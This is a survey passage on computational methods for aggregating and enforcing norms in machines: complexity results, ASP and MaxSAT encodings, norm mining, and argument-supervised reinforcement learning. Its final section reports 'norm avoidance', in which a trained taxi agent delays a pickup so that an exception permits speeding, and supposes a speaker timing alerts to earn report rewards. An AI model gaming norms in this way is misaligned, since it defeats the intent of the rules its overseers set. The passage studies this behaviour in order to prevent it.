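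Merging by the sum of Hamming distances is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, prove the same for a rule that picks the consistent judgments closest to those of the agents. For the seven agents who judged whether to report a recording, a program can find out whether a closest position requires a report by asking five yes-or-no questions. There are three propositions, so the total distance is at most 21. The program first asks whether some consistent position has a total distance of 10 or less (yes), then tries 5 (no), 8 (yes) and 7 (no), so the smallest distance is 8. The fifth question is whether a consistent position at that distance requires a report. Doubling the number of agents adds only about one question, but with many propositions each question may need a long search.

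Quota rules, including majority voting, only require counting. The premise-based procedure is also in P if the premises are simple propositions that determine every conclusion.

| Task | Class |
|---|---|
| Majority vote and other quota rules | P |
| Premise-based procedure with simple premises | P |
| Lexicographic combination of rankings | P |
| Grounded extension | P |
| Is an argument in some preferred extension? | NP-complete |
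| Does a stable extension exist? | NP-complete |
| Distance-based judgment aggregation | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Merging by the sum of Hamming distances | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Winner under the Kemeny rule | Θ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is an argument in every preferred extension? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| What follows from all maximal consistent subsets? | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

Logical reasoning doesn't always take more computation than voting. The grounded extension is in the same complexity class as a majority vote, while the Kemeny voting rule is as hard as distance-based merging. Both of these harder methods take a long time because they require a search for the best consistent combination. Endriss and colleagues prove that their distance-based rule is hard by translating Kemeny elections into it.

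Majority voting takes little computation, but it can be hard to check whether it will always give consistent results. It does so exactly when every inconsistent set of judgments on the group's propositions contains an inconsistent set of at most two. The propositions *p*, *q* and "*p* and *q*" fail this test, because accepting *p* and *q* but rejecting their conjunction is inconsistent, although any two of these judgments are compatible. Endriss and colleagues find that checking such conditions is typically about as hard as the last two tasks in the table. However, the group has to check only once for each list of propositions.

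Complexity might also protect a group from manipulation. If agents want a result that differs from their own judgments on as few propositions as possible, deciding whether an agent can gain by lying is NP-complete under the premise-based procedure. Endriss and colleagues caution that such results may not protect groups in practice.

### Giving the problem to a solver

Researchers rarely write a new program for each of these problems. They translate the norms into the input language of a general solver.

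One such language is answer set programming, in which the user describes a problem with rules and a solver finds sets of conclusions that satisfy them. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, write norms as weak constraints, which a solution may break with a penalty. For each action, their program generates candidate solutions that differ in whether the action is obligatory or forbidden and whether the agent does it. Hard rules exclude solutions in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent fails to do something obligatory. Each norm penalizes solutions that omit the obligation it creates. A lower-priority penalty on every obligation keeps the program from adding obligations that no norm supports.

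Each penalty has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight at the highest level, then at each lower level in turn. In an example that goes back to Plato, you have promised to meet a friend for dinner when your child needs to go to hospital. Helping your child is a level 3 duty and going to dinner is a level 2 duty. A hard rule excludes doing both, so in the only solution you help your child, and no number of dinners at level 2 could change that. Within a level, weights add up. If keeping three small promises matters as much as keeping one large one, each small promise can have a weight of 1 and the large one a weight of 3. Levels work like a ranking of norms and weights work like merging by sum, so a designer can combine the two methods in one program.

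The encoding also separates exceptions from norms about what to do after a violation, which one of the sorting procedures for merging rules failed to separate. An exception removes a norm's penalty. A norm that requires the speaker to delete an unauthorised recording adds its own penalty, and the penalty for making the recording remains.

However, the duty to go to dinner disappears from the solution, because the hard rules exclude any obligation that the agent doesn't meet. The agent therefore has no record that it owes its friend an apology. A court awarding damages for a broken contract, as in the case of the sunken ship, would need such a record.

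Hatschka and colleagues use their method to filter the moves of a program that plays a version of Pac-Man with ethical rules. They report that the program plays about as well as it did with an earlier method and behaves more ethically.

Benzmüller and colleagues take a more general approach with LogiKEy, a framework for defining deontic logics inside higher-order logic, which allows statements about all properties and relations as well as all things. The usual meaning of O*p*, that *p* is true in every acceptable world, then becomes an ordinary definition that existing theorem provers can use. If the logic is unsuitable, the designer can replace this definition without writing a new prover.

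Suppose a company must process personal data lawfully, must keep data that it processes lawfully, and must erase data that it processes unlawfully. It has processed some data unlawfully. A direct translation into standard deontic logic yields both a duty to keep the data and a duty to erase them, which axiom D forbids. A prover can find this contradiction, and the designer can then try a logic such as Åqvist's, where it doesn't arise. But no program can answer every question in higher-order logic, so a prover may search indefinitely. The framework is therefore better suited to testing norms in advance than to guiding a speaker that has to act immediately.

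### Two conflicting norms in MaxSAT

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, instead simplify the logic by applying obligations and prohibitions only to single statements, such as "the speaker reports", and not to combinations, such as "the speaker reports or deletes". An action can be both obligatory and forbidden without a contradiction. Without beliefs, deciding whether a set of formulas in this logic can all be true together is NP-complete, as in propositional logic.

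One way to choose an action is to translate the norms into a weighted partial MaxSAT problem. Every solution must satisfy the problem's hard clauses. Each soft clause has a weight, and the solver minimises the total weight of the soft clauses left unsatisfied.

Suppose the speaker believes that it has recorded a private threat. One norm requires it to report threats and has a weight of 3. Another forbids it to report private conversations and has a weight of 2. Let *r* mean that the speaker reports, *a* that it breaks the reporting norm, and *b* that it breaks the privacy norm. The instance is:

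- Hard: *a* is true exactly when *r* is false. As clauses, this is (*a* or *r*) and (not *a* or not *r*).
- Hard: *b* is true exactly when *r* is true. As clauses, this is (*b* or not *r*) and (not *b* or *r*).
- Soft: not *a*, with weight 3.
- Soft: not *b*, with weight 2.

Only two assignments satisfy the hard clauses:

| *r* | *a* | *b* | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | 2 |
| no | yes | no | 3 |

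The speaker reports the threat. If the weights were swapped, it would stay silent. It would also stay silent if a second user submitted another privacy norm with a weight of 2, because a report would then violate privacy norms with a total weight of 4. The number of supporters therefore matters, as it does in merging by sum.

The solver finds the decision with the lowest total penalty but can't determine whether 3 and 2 are the right weights. Engesser and Ciabattoni acknowledge that someone has to choose the weights when several norms interact. The stakeholders could therefore agree on every norm and on the solver but still disagree about the two weights that decide the case.

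Machines also often have incomplete information. In the main example of Engesser and Ciabattoni, a norm with weight 1 requires a self-driving car to move right if an emergency vehicle is approaching, and a norm with weight 2 forbids this if a cyclist is there. The car has information that an emergency vehicle is approaching, but not about whether there is a cyclist. In the worst case, moving right violates the norm with weight 2, while staying violates the norm with weight 1, so the car stays. If there is no cyclist, moving right would have violated neither norm.

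The best decision given the car's beliefs always matches the best decision given the facts if the norms depend only on what the car believes and those beliefs are true. To depend only on beliefs, the norm "don't move right if there is a cyclist" can be rewritten as "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". Rewriting both norms this way can also remove the conflict. If the car must move right only when it has ruled out a cyclist, the two norms never apply together and no weights are needed. But whoever rewrote them has already decided that a possible cyclist takes priority over the emergency vehicle.

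The wording would matter just as much for the speaker, which can't be certain that the voices didn't come from a film. "Report if you believe there is a threat" and "report if you can't rule out a threat" would lead to very different numbers of calls to the police. The translation into MaxSAT takes polynomial time, but solving the resulting problem can still take a long time. Engesser and Ciabattoni have yet to implement and test the method.

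### Where formal norms come from

All these solvers need norms written in a formal language, which few stakeholders use. A table with a row for every situation avoids this problem but grows quickly, since ten yes/no conditions require 1,024 rows.

If experts have drafted a long list of norms, binary linear programming can select a compatible set from it. Each norm gets a variable that is 1 if the group adopts it and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the total value of the adopted norms, subject to limits on which can go together. Suppose there are three candidates:

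| Variable | Norm | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | Never pass on a private conversation. | 6 |
| *y* | Report every threat. | 5 |
| *z* | Pass on nothing private except threats. | 4 |

The norm *x* conflicts with *y* and makes *z* pointless. The program therefore maximises 6*x* + 5*y* + 4*z*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 1 and *x* + *z* ≤ 1. It selects *y* and *z*, for a total of 9, whereas someone who started with the most valuable norm would adopt only *x*, for a total of 6. As with MaxSAT, somebody has to supply the values, and the program can only select from norms already drafted.

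Norm mining looks for norms in data instead. Alcaraz reviews about fifteen years of this work. The simplest methods count how often people behave in a certain way and propose a norm once the count passes a threshold. Others compare how likely the data would be if a norm existed with how likely they would be if it didn't. Suppose visitors take off their shoes 90% of the time where a norm requires it and 50% of the time elsewhere. Seeing five visitors in a row take them off multiplies the odds that the norm exists by (0.9/0.5)⁵, or about 19.

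But a habit isn't necessarily a norm. As Alcaraz points out, someone who takes the lift to the tenth floor isn't obeying a duty to avoid the stairs. Prohibitions are hard to find because, if everybody obeys one, the data contain no violations or punishments, and the forbidden act may look like something nobody wanted to do. Some methods can't distinguish a personal norm from a norm of the whole group, which is a serious problem if the aim is to model what each stakeholder wants. Alcaraz also cites evidence that people don't expect machines and humans to follow the same moral standards, so norms mined from human behaviour may be wrong for a speaker. The search can also take a lot of computation. For norms with conditions and deadlines, finding even one that correctly separates good behaviour from bad is NP-complete.

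Written rules are a more direct source. One tool that Alcaraz describes extracts norms from bug reports in open-source software projects. It missed about a quarter of the norms (recall 0.74), and about a quarter of the norms it reported were false positives (precision 0.73).

Language models can now translate ordinary sentences into formal rules, but a fluent translation can still change the result. Suppose a user says, "Don't share private conversations unless someone is in danger." A model could translate this as a prohibition that applies only when nobody is in danger. It could also keep the general prohibition and add a permission, or even a duty, to share when someone is in danger. Under the rules of the Jiminy advisor, a permission can defeat every conflicting obligation, including legal ones, while the narrower prohibition defeats nothing when someone is in danger because it doesn't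 apply. The user probably didn't have this difference in mind. Alcaraz suggests that language models could conduct the discussion between stakeholders and keep a formal transcript that a program can verify. This would catch errors in the reasoning, but not a mistranslation of what the user meant. To check the translation, a designer could show the user what the system would do in a few test cases.

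### One vocabulary and one list of conflicts

Most of the methods assume that all stakeholders use the same terms. If they don't, even correct translations may not be combined properly. For example, if a user refers to "private conversations" and the law refers to "personal data", a solver can't connect the two without a constitutive norm, such as one that counts every private conversation as personal data. The stakeholders may disagree about that norm. They may also use the same word for different things, which can create an apparent conflict or hide a real one.

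The methods also require information about which actions are incompatible. In the MaxSAT example, both norms were about *r*, so the conflict was explicit. Suppose the user had written "keep private conversations confidential" instead, and a program had turned "keep confidential" into a separate proposition *c*. The solver would then satisfy both norms by making *r* and *c* true, and the speaker would treat the conversation as both reported and confidential. To prevent this, someone has to add a hard clause that rules out both being true.

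Hatschka and colleagues make listing the incompatibilities a separate step of their method and observe that incompatibility depends on context. For example, a person can usually watch a film while browsing the internet, but perhaps not on an old smartphone. Stakeholders often disagree about what belongs on the list. A manufacturer may claim that an anonymous report to the police keeps a conversation confidential, and the user may deny it. Removing one entry can change the decision. In the Jiminy advisor example, the speaker stopped reporting the planned killings once compliance with the law no longer conflicted with privacy.

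In Alcaraz's system, stakeholders may disagree about which arguments defeat which, but they all choose from one set of arguments fixed in advance. None can raise a new objection while the system is running. The system therefore cannot resolve disputes like the one about Hal's insulin, which took a new argument to resolve.

### Teaching a taxi with stakeholders' arguments

Alcaraz uses arguments to supervise reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards which ones to repeat. The Jiminy advisor decides what a device should do before it acts. This system, called π-NoCCHIO, judges what the program has done, and the program learns to avoid bad judgments. In the main example, the program drives a taxi, and the stakeholders are a taxi company and the law. After each action, the system takes four steps:

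1. It turns the new situation into facts, such as that the taxi has stopped on the road.
2. Each stakeholder's model turns the facts into arguments about whether a norm applies.
3. For each norm separately, the system combines the stakeholders' arguments into one graph and computes the grounded extension.
4. If the norm survives and the taxi hasn't complied with it, the taxi receives a violation signal of −1.

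One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company argues for an exception because the vehicle is a taxi. The counterargument on the law's side is that a nearby car park has plenty of free spaces. This defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the taxi has violated it.

The taxi learns two estimates for each action: how much reward it can expect from then on, and how many violations. It first keeps only the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose that a customer is waiting, the speed limit is 50 km/h, and there is a car park nearby:

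| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives at 50 km/h. If the system subtracted a penalty for each violation, a large enough reward could make a violation worthwhile. Because the estimates include future violations, the taxi can also accept one violation now to avoid two later. An advisor that judges each moment separately can't do this.

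After training, the taxi no longer needs the stakeholders' models. This keeps their norms confidential and saves computing time on the road. But the taxi then can't explain its decisions from the graph unless someone reconnects the models, as an investigator could do after an accident.

The design handles disputes about exceptions better than conflicts between norms. If the arguments for and against applying a norm defeat each other, the design uses a ranking of the stakeholders to decide, and if the ranking doesn't settle the dispute, the norm doesn't apply. Unresolved disputes therefore give the machine more freedom. Suppose a smart speaker with this design records a private threat, and separate debates conclude that the duty to report and the duty of privacy both apply. Reporting the threat and keeping it private then each count as one violation, so the speaker does whatever earns more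 reward, and the manufacturer probably sets the rewards. To prevent this, a designer can give the norms different weights or an order of priority, which Alcaraz allows, but this again raises the question of who sets them.

In the tests, the taxi moved around a grid of 10 by 10 squares, picked up a passenger and drove to a building. It was not allowed to drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road. The last two norms had exceptions. Training took 2 million steps, or about ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

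| Environment | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic version | Reward of 77 out of a possible 79, no violations |
| B | No time penalty before the pickup, and a reward for it | Reward of 140.5, the maximum, with no violations |
| C | At random, a simulated human enforces the speed limit despite an exception | The taxi obeys |
| D | A shortcut crosses the pavement | A version that tolerates one violation takes the shortcut and earns more, while the strict version doesn't |

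The possible rewards in the table are the highest a taxi can get without a violation. In environment B, the average reward first fell during training, as the taxi learned not to pick up the passenger waiting on the road. It rose again once the taxi found another passenger at a parking spot.

These results show that the parts work together in a small world with hand-written facts. Alcaraz compares only two versions of the same system, so the tests don't show whether arguments work better than a simple list of forbidden actions. In the taxi's graphs, no two arguments defeat each other, so the ranking of stakeholders has no effect. The taxi also learns partly by breaking norms, which is harmless on a grid but could do harm on a street. Real devices would need larger learning systems and a way to recognise facts from cameras or microphones, and Alcaraz leaves both to future work.

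### Learning exceptions from examples

A household can't be expected to draw argument graphs, so Alcaraz also developed ARIA, a program that learns them from examples of behaviour. Each example lists some facts and whether someone took a certain action. ARIA starts with a single argument for the action and adds one arrow at a time, looking for the graph with the fewest errors. If two graphs tie, it chooses the one with fewer arrows. A person can then read the graph to see which facts count against the action and which facts cancel these objections.

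Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that is accurate but harder to interpret. Both learned from 70% of each data set and predicted the remaining 30%. The figures are average percentages of correct predictions over ten runs:

| Data | Standard classifier | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in the US Congress | 95.6 | 95.7 |
| Breast cancer | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Heart disease | 57.8 | 79.3 |
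| Irises | 96.0 | 93.3 |
| Wines | 99.1 | 91.7 |
| Thyroid disease | 93.5 | 94.3 |
| Average | 89.5 | 91.5 |
| Average without heart disease | 95.9 | 93.9 |

ARIA's higher average depends entirely on the heart disease data, where the standard classifier did unusually badly, perhaps because of how it was set up. On the other five data sets, ARIA was about two percentage points less accurate on average. That loss may be acceptable in exchange for a graph that people can read. ARIA and two variants of it performed too similarly overall to show which is best.

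None of these data sets contains norms. A seventh data set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people choose whom a self-driving car should save. From 200 such choices, ARIA learned a graph that predicted 98.4% of the test cases correctly. In one case, the graph's answer is to save two people crossing the road legally rather than five crossing illegally. The graph predicts what people choose, but they might not accept that answer as a norm if someone stated it to them. Alcaraz tested the components separately and wrote the taxi's norms by hand. Nobody has yet shown that one can mine norms from real stakeholders, learn their exceptions and train a machine on the result.

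### Norm avoidance

In environment B, the company's model exempted taxis from the speed limit when they were running late with a passenger in the evening. The taxi therefore waited until evening to collect its passenger, so that it could speed without committing a violation. The exception was meant only for taxis that were late unintentionally.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The machine makes a norm inapplicable and then does what the norm would have forbidden. People do this too. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, some people reportedly adopted a dog because dog owners were allowed outside for walks. Suppose a smart speaker is allowed to report a private conversation to the police only if the household fails to respond to an alert, and it earns a reward for every report. It could learn to send its alerts when everyone is asleep.

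A stakeholder manipulates the Jiminy advisor by changing the norms, but a machine can avoid a norm by changing the facts so that the norm doesn't apply. Making the norms public and having honest stakeholders doesn't prevent this. Counting violations doesn't help either, because avoiding a norm in this way isn't a violation.

Forbidding a machine from ever using an exception would be too strict. A car may have good reason to drive on the pavement if an obstacle blocks the road and there is no other route. Alcaraz therefore asks whether the machine is responsible for the exception. In addition to rewards and violations, the machine learns how likely each action is to make a norm inapplicable. It counts as responsible if it chose one action when another was less likely to make the norm inapplicable.

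Alcaraz tested three remedies on six small cases. The simplest first minimises violations, then minimises breaches of norms that the machine made inapplicable, and then maximises the reward. It produced correct behaviour in four cases, whereas a program that only maximised reward did so in one. For example, it stopped a tram from waiting for extra passengers so that it would be late enough to be allowed to speed. But when an obstacle blocked the road, the machine drove on the pavement even though there was a legal detour. The second remedy also gives the machine its goals and makes it prefer a route to them that complies with every norm. With this remedy, the machine took the detour and behaved correctly in five cases.

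In the remaining case, a household's energy system uses less than its share of the common supply so that its neighbours can have more. Using less also triggers an exception that allows the system to buy cheap electricity from the national grid and store it. Alcaraz thinks the system should be able to do both, because sharing was a legitimate goal of its own. The third remedy allows this and gave the correct answer in all six cases. However, Alcaraz chose the cases and decided which answers counted as correct, and concedes that someone who disagrees about the energy system could prefer the second remedy.

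The last two remedies require a designer to list the machine's legitimate goals. If "share energy with the neighbours" is on the list, a system whose only real goal is cheap electricity can share a little and then buy any amount. The six cases were very small and involved no chance, and Alcaraz did not try the remedies on the taxi that had learned to wait for the evening. The remedies also don't cover machines that work together. If two taxis each create the exception that the other uses, neither is responsible for the exception it uses.
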